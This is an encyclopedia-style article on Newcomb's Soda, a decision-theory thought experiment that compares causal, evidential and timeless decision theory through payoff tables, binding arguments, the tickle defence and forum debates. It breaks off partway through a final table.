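# Newcomb's Soda

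## The soda problem and the theories it was built to test

Newcomb's Soda is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky devised it in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2010 paper from the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). A person drinks a randomly assigned soda and then picks an ice cream. Picking chocolate is a sign that she drank a soda worth a million dollars. Picking vanilla pays her an extra thousand dollars, whichever soda she drank. Philosophers had argued about Newcomb's Problem since 1969, and Yudkowsky wanted a companion case with the same sums of money but a different link between the choice and the million.

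### The trial

In the problem as Yudkowsky states it, you will shortly drink one of two sodas in a double-blind clinical trial, so neither you nor the people running it know which soda you get. A pseudo-random algorithm assigns the Chocolate Soda to half the subjects and the Vanilla Soda to the other half. The Chocolate Soda produces a strong desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda produces an equally strong desire for vanilla. You cannot detect this desire by introspection, so your only clue to it is the ice cream you end up picking.

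After the soda you enter a room that holds one chocolate and one vanilla ice cream, and you may eat only one of them. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda gets a million dollars, and those who drank the Vanilla Soda get nothing for it. Separately, anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets a thousand dollars. That leaves four possible payments:

| | You eat chocolate | You eat vanilla |
|---|---|---|
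| You drank the Chocolate Soda | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You drank the Vanilla Soda | $0 | $1,000 |

Your choice of ice cream has no effect on the million. You have already drunk one of the two sodas by the time you see the two flavours, and nothing you eat can change which one it was. Within either row, vanilla is worth $1,000 more.

You also know how earlier subjects fared. Of those who ate chocolate, 90% had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and of those who ate vanilla, 90% had drunk the Vanilla Soda. This figure runs from the ice cream back to the soda. In general that is a different number from the share of Chocolate Soda drinkers who go on to eat chocolate, but in this trial the two coincide. If a share c of the subjects ate chocolate, then Chocolate Soda drinkers make up 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) of the trial. The algorithm fixes that total at one half, so c must be one half as well. For 1,000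 earlier subjects, the record looks like this:

| | Ate chocolate | Ate vanilla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drank the Chocolate Soda | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Drank the Vanilla Soda | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Average payment | $900,000 | $101,000 | |

The 500 chocolate eaters received $450 million in total, an average of $900,000 each. Of the 500 vanilla eaters, 50 received $1,001,000 and 450 received $1,000, for a total of $50.5 million and an average of $101,000 each. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that chocolate was by far the more profitable flavour.

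But among subjects who drank the same soda, the vanilla eaters did better by $1,000. This was true both of the 500 who drank the Chocolate Soda and of the 500 who drank the Vanilla Soda. (Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.) The chocolate eaters were richer on average because nine in ten of them had drunk the Chocolate Soda, which carries a $1 million prize. The trial pays out 500 of these prizes regardless of what anyone eats.

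### Two rules for choosing, and Newcomb's Problem

So there are two comparisons you could make, and decision theorists have a rule to go with each.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the probability of an outcome can depend on which option the agent takes, and that in CDT this dependence is causal rather than merely evidential. Your choice of ice cream cannot affect which soda you drank, so a follower of CDT compares the flavours separately for each soda and eats vanilla.

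Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, here in dollars. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes the evidential question as which act would be the best news to hear you had taken. Learning that you had eaten chocolate would be very good news about your soda, so on a straightforward application of EDT, you eat chocolate.

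The best-known case in which these rules give different answers is Newcomb's Problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing").

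A follower of EDT takes only box B, because people who do that nearly always find a million dollars in it. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because the million is either already in box B or it isn't, and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Both arguments have convinced many people. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and recalls Nozick's warning that it is not enough to repeat one of the arguments "loudly and slowly".

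### Smoking, gum and Solomon's Problem

People disagree much less about another group of cases, the medical Newcomb problems. In these, an act is a sign of some condition because both have a common cause, but the act does not cause the condition. Neal traces them to an example of Nozick's, in which a woman is deciding whether to go to graduate school. She knows that a certain gene both draws people towards academic life and gives them a terrible illness in middle age. She may carry the gene, but turning down the place would not remove it.

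The smoking lesion is now the standard example. Yudkowsky and Soares give it stakes that match those of Newcomb's Problem. In their version, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Smoking itself does not cause cancer, and only 1% of people without the lesion get the disease. The agent can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

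Under CDT she smokes, since she enjoys it and it does her no harm. Under a simple reading of EDT she refrains, because smoking would be terrible news about her arteries. Nearly everyone sides with CDT. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, reports almost universal agreement that refraining is the wrong advice, and Neal knows of nobody who dissents. The case is so uncontroversial that *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses it as a teaching example and leaves the far more disputed Newcomb's Problem for the end. Most defenders of EDT agree that she should smoke, and many argue that EDT, properly applied, gives that answer too. According to this argument, known as the "tickle defence", she can feel her own craving and so already has the bad news.

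Yudkowsky's own medical case replaces cigarettes with chewing gum, so the reader need not keep setting aside the fact that real smoking causes real cancer. He calls this class of problem Solomon's Problem. In the chewing-gum version a gene, CGTA, makes its carriers highly prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. The gum itself protects against abscesses. These are the death rates:

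| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Does not chew gum | 99% | 11% |

Chewing gum lowers the risk of dying from an abscess by ten percentage points for carriers and by three for everyone else. But gum-chewers can still die far more often than abstainers, because so many of them carry the gene. If nine in ten chewers are carriers and only one in ten abstainers is, about 81% of the chewers die of abscesses, compared with about 20% of the abstainers. The same reversal occurs in the soda trial, where the outcome is money instead of death.

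The gum case is in one respect a stronger objection to EDT than the smoking lesion. Smoking in the lesion story gives the smoker some pleasure without changing her risk of cancer, whereas chewing gum reduces the danger that it is evidence of. Someone who gives up gum to avoid bad news about her genes makes herself more likely to die.

### One structure or two?

Anyone who wants to take one box and also chew the gum has to explain why the two problems should be treated differently. Many philosophers held that Newcomb's Problem and the medical cases share the same structure, so a consistent person must treat them alike. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, in both cases a background process that the agent's physical act cannot affect has settled whether she gets the big prize, and she then decides whether to accept a small, certain gain. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a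 rational agent therefore has two consistent options, either to two-box and smoke, following CDT, or to one-box and refrain, following EDT.

Refraining looks plainly wrong, so this argument strongly supports two-boxing. But two-boxers usually go home with $1,000 while one-boxers go home with a million, which is embarrassing for causal theorists. They usually reply that the predictor has set up a game that rewards irrational people, and that an agent who faces such a game is unlucky rather than bad at reasoning.

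Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommends both taking one box in Newcomb's Problem and chewing the gum. His attempt is timeless decision theory (TDT), under which an agent should choose as if setting the output of the abstract computation that produces its decision. Because the computation is abstract, it can run in more than one place. Yudkowsky and Soares, writing about a closely related successor theory, give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators display the same answer when given the same sum, although neither influences the other.

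A sufficiently good predictor is like the second calculator. To foresee your choice, she must somehow model your reasoning, so if you think of yourself as fixing the result of that reasoning, you should expect her forecast to match. This favours taking one box. The gene CGTA does not model your reasoning. It gives you a taste for gum and separately causes a weak throat. Imagining that your reasoning came out differently gives you no reason to imagine a different gene, so you should chew the gum.

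Although Neal defends CDT, he also thinks the right choice depends on how the predictor makes her prediction. If she uses statistics about which kinds of people take one box, he thinks you should take both. If she instead runs a detailed simulation of your thoughts, Neal assumes a view of the mind on which the simulated person is conscious and cannot tell herself apart from the original. You might then be the simulation, in which case your choice causes the box to be full or empty, and a follower of CDT who cares about the person outside takes one box. Neal and Yudkowsky disagree about which theory is right, but both think the correlation between choices and prizes is not enough to settle what to do.

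### Why a soda

The gum case and Newcomb's Problem are hard to compare directly because they differ in much besides their causes. The gum case is about death and involves an ordinary medical study, while Newcomb's Problem is about money and involves a predictor with extraordinary powers. A person who answers the two differently might be responding to any of these differences.

Newcomb's Soda removes most of the differences between Newcomb's Problem and Solomon's Problem. Its four payments are the same as in Newcomb's Problem, with choosing chocolate equivalent to taking one box and choosing vanilla equivalent to taking both. Its causal structure is that of Solomon's Problem, because a soda, like a gene, produces both the inclination and the prize, and nobody has predicted anything. The earlier subjects' record replaces the predictor's record, at 90% instead of 99%.

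This challenges the popular argument that one-boxing is right because one-boxers end up rich, since chocolate eaters end up rich too. Someone who takes one box only because people who do so win more on average seems bound to eat the chocolate and, by the same reasoning, to give up the gum. Under Yudkowsky's TDT, you take one box and eat vanilla. His reason for one-boxing is that the predictor has modelled your reasoning, and it doesn't carry over to the soda, which, like the gene, models nothing.

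The soda also differs from the gene in timing. A carrier of CGTA has had the gene since birth, long before she could make any decision about gum. In the soda trial, you know all the rules before you drink anything, so you could bind yourself to a flavour before the algorithm assigns your soda.

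## Choosing before the soda and choosing after it

Suppose you could commit to a flavour on the morning of the trial and then choose it at the ice cream table without reconsidering. Yudkowsky imagines people who have evolved this ability so that they can stick to their diets. He argues that a follower of EDT would commit to vanilla in the morning but would want chocolate by the afternoon.

### The argument

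An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes to act, she chooses what she would have chosen for that moment in advance. Ulysses is the usual example of someone who was not. He knew that he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them, so he arranged to be tied to the mast. Yudkowsky's argument that EDT has a similar fault runs as follows:

1. A binding choice made before the soda is no evidence about which soda you will get. The algorithm gives you an even chance of the Chocolate Soda whatever you have resolved, so binding yourself to vanilla is worth $501,000 on average and binding yourself to chocolate is worth $500,000. A follower of EDT prefers to bind herself to vanilla.
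2. Once she has drunk the soda and faces the ice cream, she prefers chocolate, because of the 90% figure.
3. The payment for eating a given flavour does not depend on when you decided to eat it. A Vanilla Soda drinker who eats vanilla gets $1,000 whether she made up her mind at breakfast or at the table.
4. So her preference has reversed although the payments have not, and EDT is dynamically inconsistent.

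She has learned nothing in the meantime that could explain the reversal. She knew at breakfast that she would drink one of the sodas, and she cannot tell which one she drank.

### What the change of mind costs

Somebody could charge her for both preferences. If she foresees that she will eat chocolate when left free, whichever soda she drinks, then she should pay up to $1,000 in the morning to anyone who can hold her to vanilla. (If she expects to behave like the earlier subjects, half of whom ate vanilla anyway, binding is worth only $500 to her.)

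In the afternoon the same person offers to release her. If she applies the 90% figure to herself, chocolate is now worth $900,000 and vanilla $101,000, so she would pay up to $799,000 to be released. This assumes that turning down the offer is as bad a sign as choosing vanilla. If she thought that someone who stayed bound had an even chance of having drunk the Chocolate Soda, she would pay only up to $399,000.

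At the highest prices, she has spent $800,000 to eat chocolate, which she could have done for free. If the sodas don't influence who follows EDT, only half of these customers will have drunk the Chocolate Soda, so on average they will receive $500,000 and lose $300,000 overall.

She might foresee this. In *No Regrets* (2007), the philosopher Frank Arntzenius describes someone who would pay ten cents today to change a future order from orange juice to coffee, knowing that tomorrow she will pay another ten cents to change it back. He accepts that she may sensibly refuse to make the first payment, but still finds such foreseeable switches "deeply worrying". In the soda trial, she avoids the swindle by refusing the first payment, but she still eats chocolate and so gives up the $1,000 for vanilla.

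Followers of CDT have the reverse problem with Newcomb's boxes. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. Before she makes her prediction, binding yourself to one box causes her to fill it, with 90% probability, so CDT recommends paying for the binding. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls this advice uncontroversial. After the prediction, a follower of CDT would pay for an unexpected chance to take both boxes. The two sums are the same as in the soda trial, but in the opposite order:

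| | Most she would pay beforehand to be bound | Most she would pay afterwards to be released |
|---|---|---|
| Follower of EDT, Newcomb's Soda | $1,000 (to vanilla) | $799,000 |
| Follower of CDT, Newcomb's Problem | $799,000 (to one box) | $1,000 |

### When two decisions count as the same

The third premise is the disputed one. Yudkowsky calls a problem time-invariant if an agent who performs a given act at a given time gets the same outcome regardless of when she decided on it. He thinks paying to decide early reveals a fault only when the problem is time-invariant. If deciding early gets you a better outcome, there is nothing wrong with paying to do so.

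A defender of EDT can reply that the two vanilla decisions differ in news value. Deciding on vanilla before drinking the soda gives you no evidence about which soda you will get, whereas deciding on it afterwards is a sign that you have missed out on a million dollars.

A defender of CDT can say something similar about Newcomb's Problem. Resolving before the prediction to take one box causes the predictor to fill it, but making the same decision after the prediction has no effect on what the box contains. On this view, the follower of CDT commits himself in order to influence the predictor, and he prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 throughout.

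Yudkowsky answers that either both excuses work or neither does. If a difference in news value does not excuse EDT, then a difference in causal effects does not excuse CDT, and he thinks the purpose of decision theory is to achieve good outcomes. But he admits that he has not yet made the case for judging sameness purely by outcomes, and he does not yet insist on this criticism of CDT.

It is also less clear than it looks that the outcomes in the soda trial are the same whether people choose before or after the soda. People who bind themselves to vanilla beforehand will collect $501,000 on average, while the earlier subjects who ate vanilla collected an average of $101,000. By this comparison, the time of decision seems to matter a great deal. The same comparison in Newcomb's Problem shows no difference, because the predictor foresees one-boxing equally well whether people commit to it before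 the prediction or decide on it afterward. So if group averages are the right way to judge whether the outcomes are the same, CDT is inconsistent and EDT is not.

Yudkowsky's later discussion suggests solving this by looking at the mechanism that produces the payments rather than at the record. In his example, a vaccine has made everyone who tried it ill for a month, but only because they all happened to carry a certain gene. People without the gene would be foolish to go by that record. In the soda trial, payment depends on the soda and the flavour, not on when the decision is made. This approach seems right, but it requires comparing the two vanilla decisions with the soda held fixed. A follower of EDT does not hold the soda fixed when she compares flavours, so she may not see why she should do so here.

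Yudkowsky then turns to a broader test, reflective consistency, which an agent fails if she wishes she had a different decision rule. He does not treat every failure as irrational. If a superintelligence threatened to kill your daughter unless you chose between two boxes by alphabetical order, you would want to become an alphabetiser, but this would not count against your old rule. He therefore restricts the test to problems whose mechanism responds only to what agents decide, not to how they decide it. He counts Newcomb's Problem among these and concludes that CDT fails the test on it.

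### Would a follower of EDT really bind herself to vanilla?

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a 2013 post by the pseudonymous Pallas on the forum LessWrong, disputes the first premise as part of a longer case for eating chocolate. Pallas agrees that EDT recommends vanilla if you are the only subject who can bind herself, but regards this as a different problem from the one the earlier subjects faced. If the earlier subjects had all bound themselves too, and the 90% figure still held, binding yourself to vanilla would put you in a group that mostly drank the Vanilla Soda. EDT would then recommend chocolate both before and after the soda, and there would be no inconsistency.

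With random assignment, that second trial could only happen by a fluke. If 500 people bind themselves to chocolate before the algorithm runs, about 250 of them will get the Chocolate Soda. If 450 did, the obvious explanation would be that the assignment depended on what people had resolved. That would turn the trial into Newcomb's Problem. Binding yourself to chocolate would help cause the million, so a follower of CDT would do it too.

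A commenter on the post makes the related point that subjects who stick to a theory they held before drinking will choose independently of their soda, so the correlation disappears. Pallas answers that the soda might affect which theory a subject finds convincing. Perhaps it could, but it could not affect a resolution the subject made before drinking.

A better reason to doubt that she would pay to be bound comes from *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015), which describes two natural ways of extending EDT to a series of acts. An agent can treat either her next act alone or her whole future plan as evidence about what she will observe next. In the soda trial with the 90% figure, "stay free, then eat chocolate" is worth $900,000 under both versions, even at breakfast. Binding herself to vanilla is worth only $501,000, so she declines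 it, and her choices are consistent.

But the algorithm gives the Chocolate Soda to only half of the people who stay free. The earlier subjects, who were all free, averaged $500,500, $500 less than if they had bound themselves to vanilla. This version of EDT avoids the change of mind because its estimate is too optimistic from the start.

### Binding in the academic literature

Arntzenius makes a related objection, that EDT violates "Weak Desire Reflection", a principle that forbids foreseeable changes in what you want that result merely from learning something. In his example, Mary faces a small Newcomb's Problem, with $1 in one box and either $10 or nothing in the other. Under EDT she prefers to take one box, but she knows that once she sees the contents she will wish she had taken both, whatever they are. Similarly, a follower of EDT in Newcomb's Soda chooses chocolate, knowing that she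 would want vanilla if she were told which soda she had drunk, whichever it was. Arntzenius shows that CDT satisfies the principle in Newcomb's Problem.

In a 2008 blog post, *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz replies that an ordinary lottery also breaks the principle. Mary pays $1 for a ticket with an even chance of winning $1,000. Once she knows the result, she will take it as given and wish she had kept her dollar, whether she won or lost. Yet buying the ticket was plainly sensible. This is a good objection to the principle as stated, but a weaker defense of eating chocolate, because buying the ticket gave Mary her chance of winning, whereas eating chocolate has no effect on the soda.

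EDT's defenders might blame the lack of a binding device. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended some strange results of standard decision theory in this way in 2004. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the underlying idea the Binding Principle, which says that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. One of his test cases is a bet on a baseball game that the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning. An infallible predictor first tells the bettor whether she will win her bet. At the stakes offered, a bettor who follows EDT then backs the Red Sox whatever she hears, and loses an average of 70 cents a game. If she could have bound herself before the predictor spoke, she would have committed to backing the Yankees and gained an average of 70 cents a game.

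The Binding Principle would excuse EDT in both the baseball case and the soda trial. Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, and doing well there does not help the agent who can't. He sketches an alternative, "cohesive decision theory", on which you do what you would have bound yourself to do at the outset. In the soda trial, that seems to mean choosing vanilla. But the evidential version of his formula conditions on following a strategy, not on binding oneself to it, so it may lead to the same $900,000 estimate.

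Schwarz is wary of this approach. He imagines a demon who puts a million dollars in a box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. People who have bound themselves to one-boxing do worse in the demon's game, so whether that disposition helps you depends on which games you will face. This is a fair objection to binding yourself in general, but a weak one in the soda trial, where you know exactly which problem you will face.

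Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, distinguish two kinds of payment that EDT can recommend. In one case, an agent pays $1 not to see inside Newcomb's opaque box, because she knows that seeing the contents would lead her to take both boxes. They find this less troubling than a case in which a prisoner who may face torture pays to rig a warning light. Rigging the light makes it a weaker sign of torture but does not affect whether he is tortured.

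A follower of EDT in the soda trial might make both kinds of payment. In the morning she pays $1,000 to restrain her later self, which secures her a real $1,000. In the afternoon she pays $799,000, which gets her better news about a soda she has already drunk but loses her the money for eating vanilla.

### Four friends and Nozick's mixture

Yudkowsky thought many people without training in decision theory would take one box and eat vanilla. After writing this down, he put both problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's Problem, using a 90% figure for each. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box and chose vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate. Two of these three felt their answers were consistent, while the other sensed some inconsistency but stuck to his choices.

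Yudkowsky acknowledges that his four friends' answers are very weak evidence about people in general. They do show that some people give this pair of answers, and he uses this against Nozick's 1993 suggestion that people weigh causal and evidential value together. On Nozick's account, people take one box because the evidential stakes are so large, and they can still smoke or chew gum when those stakes are smaller.

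The soda makes this explanation hard to defend. Let w be the weight someone gives to evidential value and 1 − w the weight she gives to causal value. Taking one box is worth $799,000 more evidentially and $1,000 less causally, so she takes one box if 799,000w is greater than 1,000(1 − w), that is, if w is above 1/800. The sums for chocolate and vanilla are the same, so anyone whose w is above 1/800 should also eat chocolate, and no single weight would lead someone to take one box and eat vanilla.

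Yudkowsky takes the friends' answers as a hint that they were following some third principle, and points out that both answers match what they would have committed to in advance. But he does not report their reasons. They may have doubted that the 90% figure applied to someone who had stopped to think about the ice cream. If so, they would have seen little evidential advantage in chocolate, and Nozick's mixture would also have recommended vanilla.

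## The smoking lesion, hidden desires and whether the 90% figure applies to you

If the friends did doubt that the 90% figure applied to them, their reasoning was close to the tickle defence. On that view, a smoker who feels a craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. This argument is harder to make about the soda, because the people who drink it cannot feel the desire it gives them.

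### Lesion and soda side by side

The two problems share a common-cause structure. Here is how they compare on other points, with the lesion in Yudkowsky and Soares's version:

| | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's Soda |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the cause | Some people, for reasons the story leaves out | Half the subjects, at random |
| When they get it | Before they hear of the problem | After they learn the rules |
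| Whether they can feel the desire | Presumably, since they love smoking | No |
| Link from cause to outcome | Cancer in 99% of carriers and 1% of others | Certain |
| Link between act and cause | A correlation of unstated strength | 90% |
| Stakes | $1,000 against $1,000,000 | $1,000 against $1,000,000 |

The random assignment in the soda trial matters because it rules out any connection between what a subject thought before drinking and which soda she got. People with a smoking lesion, however, might differ from everyone else in many ways, including how they reason about cigarettes.

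The stakes matter too, though people often tell the lesion story without any figures. A 0.1% chance of a million dollars is worth $1,000, so under EDT you should eat chocolate if doing so makes it more than 0.1 percentage points likelier that you drank the Chocolate Soda. Pallas makes the same point by noting that chocolate comes out ahead if you replace the 90% figure with anything above 50.05%. A defender of EDT who wants to recommend vanilla therefore has to argue that there is almost no correlation left, not just that 90% is too high.

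### The tickle defence

Yudkowsky associates the tickle defence with the philosopher Ellery Eells, who published a version of it in 1984. The defence relies on screening off. One fact screens off a second from a third if, once you know the first, learning the second gives you no more evidence about the third. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene makes people both fond of grapes and liable to burst into flames. If you see a stranger eating grapes, you should worry about him. But if you have noticed your own fondness for grapes, you already know you have the gene, and you may as well eat them.

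The same would be true of a soda whose effects you could feel. If you noticed a craving for chocolate, you would know you were going to get the million and would be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. If you noticed a craving for vanilla, you would be choosing between nothing and $1,000. EDT would recommend vanilla in both cases.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, argues that a realistic lesion would have to lead people to smoke by changing what they want or believe. A self-aware smoker would then learn nothing new from lighting a cigarette.

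Pallas also favours evidential reasoning but rejects the tickle defence because it changes the problem. In the original gum case the gene causes people to chew gum, whereas in the tickle version it causes them to feel an urge to chew gum. If the gene acts on the choice itself, there is no urge to reveal the gene before the choice is made. Ahmed's position seems more plausible, since it is hard to see how a gene could produce a deliberate choice without first affecting what someone wants or thinks. But his argument only applies to people who are aware of their own desires and beliefs.

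The simple tickle defence fails in Newcomb's Soda because the drinkers have no access to the desire that would screen off their choice from the soda they drank.

### Reconsidering a tentative decision

Eells proposed the meta-tickle defence for people with poor introspection. As Yudkowsky describes it, you make a tentative decision, treat it as evidence about yourself, and decide again. You repeat this until your decision stops changing.

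Suppose you notice that you are leaning towards chocolate, though you can't feel the desire itself. You conclude that there is a 90% chance that you drank the Chocolate Soda. If the soda has no further influence on what you do, this chance stays at 90% whichever flavour you eat. Chocolate is then worth $900,000 and vanilla $901,000, so you switch to vanilla. If you had leaned towards vanilla at the start, the figures would have been $100,000 and $101,000, and you would have stayed with vanilla. Either way you eat vanilla, and thinking about it again gives you no reason to change.

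This only works if the soda has finished influencing you by the time you notice your leaning. If it also affects how likely you are to reconsider, then switching to vanilla is further evidence that you drank the Vanilla Soda. Given the stakes, even a tiny remaining influence would make EDT recommend chocolate again. Yudkowsky also objects to the method more generally, because it requires you to assign probabilities to your own decisions and sometimes revise them sharply, and the process is not guaranteed to converge.

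The tickle defence also has an awkward consequence for Newcomb's Problem. Leaning towards taking one box is good evidence that the box is full. If you then treat its contents as known, you gain $1,000 by taking the other box as well. According to Yudkowsky, Eells concluded that a follower of EDT would take both boxes. Most decision theorists at the time thought two-boxing was right, so they counted this in the defence's favour. Yudkowsky, who wanted to take one box, considers applying the defence to only one of the problems, but says that nobody had formalised this and that one would want to know why the problems should be treated differently.

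One possible reason is that a good predictor forecasts your final choice, including any changes of mind. If you lean towards one box and then talk yourself into taking both, she will probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. So even once you know your first leaning, your final choice is further evidence about what is in the box. The soda, by contrast, gives you a desire. If that desire affects only your first leaning, your later reasoning is no evidence of which soda you drank. On these assumptions, a follower of EDT could take one box and eat vanilla, which is also what TDT recommends.

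### How the earlier subjects came to choose

The 90% figure describes other people, so it matters how they chose. If they had all reasoned the same way regardless of which soda they drank, they would all have picked the same flavour of ice cream, and there would have been no correlation between soda and flavour.

Yudkowsky argues that in a population of CDT followers, everybody would start chewing gum as soon as the study came out, whether or not they carried the gene, so chewing would not be evidence of who had it, even for an outside observer. The same would happen if everyone followed EDT and accepted the tickle defence. If only some people had read the study, chewing would not be evidence about those readers' genes.

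To preserve the correlation, he invents a world in which most people follow EDT by instinct and have never thought of the tickle defence. About 50,000 years ago, their first statisticians drew tables of medical outcomes on cave walls, and people gave up gum to convince themselves that they didn't have the gene. This harmed those who did have it. Then a mutation spread that made carriers of the gene, and nobody else, follow a different decision theory, and these people chewed gum.

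One of the carriers, Louie, is deciding whether to chew. Yudkowsky accepts that Louie, if he chews, should conclude that he probably has the gene, but doesn't think this is a reason to abstain. If Louie's reasoning had led him to abstain, the other carriers who reason as he does would have abstained too. Abstaining would then no longer have been a sign of good genes, and more of the carriers would have died.

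In a footnote, he gives a more ordinary explanation for the soda record. He finds it plausible that 90% of those who drank the Chocolate Soda would eat chocolate, because people are so good at rationalising the answer they want. The earlier subjects may therefore have thought hard about the problem. A subject might think of an argument for chocolate that seems excellent to her, without realising that she finds it convincing because of what she drank.

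### The case for chocolate

In *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, Pallas argues that the right choice depends on what the earlier subjects knew. Pallas does not defend ignoring bad news, and agrees that a patient awaiting biopsy results would be foolish to give the hospital the wrong address, because people with and without cancer are equally able to do this.

Pallas applies the same test to the gum study. If the people in the study knew nothing about the gene's connection with gum, their behaviour is a poor guide to hers, because she does know, and she should chew. If they knew what she knows and may have reasoned as she does, she belongs to the group the statistics describe, and she should abstain. Some cases fall in between, such as a study whose subjects had heard rumours about a link.

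You learn about the soda trial as one of its subjects. Pallas thinks you should assume, unless told otherwise, that the other subjects knew what you know. On that assumption, the 90% figure applies to you and you should eat chocolate.

The commenter who objected that people who stick to a theory will choose independently of their soda also argued that you don't need to be told what the earlier subjects were like. The algorithm assigned the sodas at random, and the subjects' choices still correlated strongly with their sodas, so most of them can't have been choosing independently.

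Pallas replies that the Vanilla Soda might make causal arguments seem compelling, and the Chocolate Soda evidential ones. Pallas adds that even if this is unlikely, the argument for chocolate is weakened only in proportion. Suppose there is some chance that the 90% figure applies to you in full, and that otherwise your choice has nothing to do with your soda. With these stakes, EDT recommends chocolate as long as that chance is above one in 800.

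But Pallas also concedes a point that weakens the case. In one example, there are two buttons, and pressing A is a sign of a gene for long life. Most people with this good gene press A without thinking, and the only people who press it because of evidential reasoning have the bad gene. Pallas agrees that pressing A for evidential reasons would be foolish in this case. So the overall correlation isn't enough, and you need to know whether it holds among people who choose for the same reasons as you.

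### Perfect correlation

Pallas also considers stronger correlations. In one version, all but one in a million chocolate eaters drank the Chocolate Soda, and the same proportion of vanilla eaters drank the Vanilla Soda. By Pallas's calculation, someone who played a million times would win $999,999,000,000 by always eating chocolate and only $1,001,000,000 by always eating vanilla. If the correlation were perfect, chocolate eaters would always get $1,000,000 and vanilla eaters would always get $1,000. Pallas thinks it would be absurd to recommend vanilla in that case, and sees no reason why making the correlation very slightly weaker should change the answer.

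These totals are impossible with a fair algorithm, which will hand out about 500,000 Chocolate Sodas in a million trials. Someone who managed to eat chocolate ice cream every time would win about $500 billion, and someone who managed to eat vanilla every time would win about $501 billion. With a correlation this strong, nobody could stick to either policy, because about half the time she would drink the soda that leads to the other choice and change her mind. A commenter says of the case with a perfect correlation that if you resolve to eat chocolate and then drink the Vanilla Soda, you will for some reason give up your resolution.

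Pallas accepts that our choices are determined, and defines choosing as carrying out what other states of the world have determined. In this sense, eating chocolate can "determine" that you drank the Chocolate Soda, because no other past is compatible with eating it. But this doesn't let you get the soda you want, because if you drank the Vanilla Soda, you will eat vanilla whatever you think of the argument.

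### Which probability does EDT need?

Another commenter argues that EDT recommends vanilla after all. If you follow EDT, you should look only at what happens to other people who follow it. Suppose they all eat chocolate because EDT recommends it. Half of them will have drunk the Chocolate Soda and half the Vanilla Soda, so among them eating chocolate is no evidence of which soda they drank, and they might as well eat vanilla and collect the $1,000. The commenter points out that this argument doesn't carry over to Newcomb's Problem. If everyone who follows EDT takes one box, the predictor foresees this and fills the box for all of them.

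This is a good argument if you know that you follow EDT and that the soda didn't influence whether you do. It fails if the soda affects who follows EDT, as Pallas suggests it might.

Commenters below the post debate at length whether EDT allows you to set the overall record aside like this. One describes doctors who decide which HIV patients to treat partly by how ill they are. The records can then show more deaths among treated patients even if the drug helps, and the commenter challenges followers of EDT to explain how they would avoid withholding it. Another replies that EDT uses the probability that this patient will die if you treat him, given everything you know, including how the earlier doctors chose, rather than the frequency in the records.

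The first commenter objects that you need a causal model to work this out, and that anyone who uses one is really following CDT. But using causal knowledge to estimate a probability doesn't commit you to CDT's rule for choosing. As the defender of EDT points out, the two theories still disagree about Newcomb's Problem, where your choice is evidence about the prediction. So in the soda trial, a follower of EDT may reject the 90% figure if she has good reason to think her soda isn't influencing her choice the way the earlier subjects' sodas influenced theirs.

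### Deciding when you might not be in control

One commenter suggests that you have a 10% chance of free will, in which case you should eat vanilla, and a 90% chance that the soda compels you, in which case your reasoning makes no difference. The commenter wasn't quite satisfied with this, and the numbers don't fit the trial. If the free choosers split evenly between the flavours, 95% of chocolate eaters would have drunk the Chocolate Soda, rather than 90%. Neither the commenter nor Yudkowsky works out a version that fits, though it is easy to construct one.

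Suppose the soda determines the choice of 80% of subjects, and the other 20% choose freely and split evenly. Of 1,000 subjects, 500 drink the Chocolate Soda. It makes 400 of them eat chocolate, and 50 of the 100 who choose freely also eat chocolate. Of the 500 who drink the Vanilla Soda, 100 choose freely, and 50 of those eat chocolate. This makes 500 chocolate eaters, of whom 450 drank the Chocolate Soda, which is the required 90%.

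Now suppose that you resolve on a flavour without knowing whether you are free. Your resolution has no connection with your soda and takes effect only if you are free:

| Your situation | Chance | You resolve on chocolate | You resolve on vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate Soda dictates your choice | 40% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Vanilla Soda dictates your choice | 40% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
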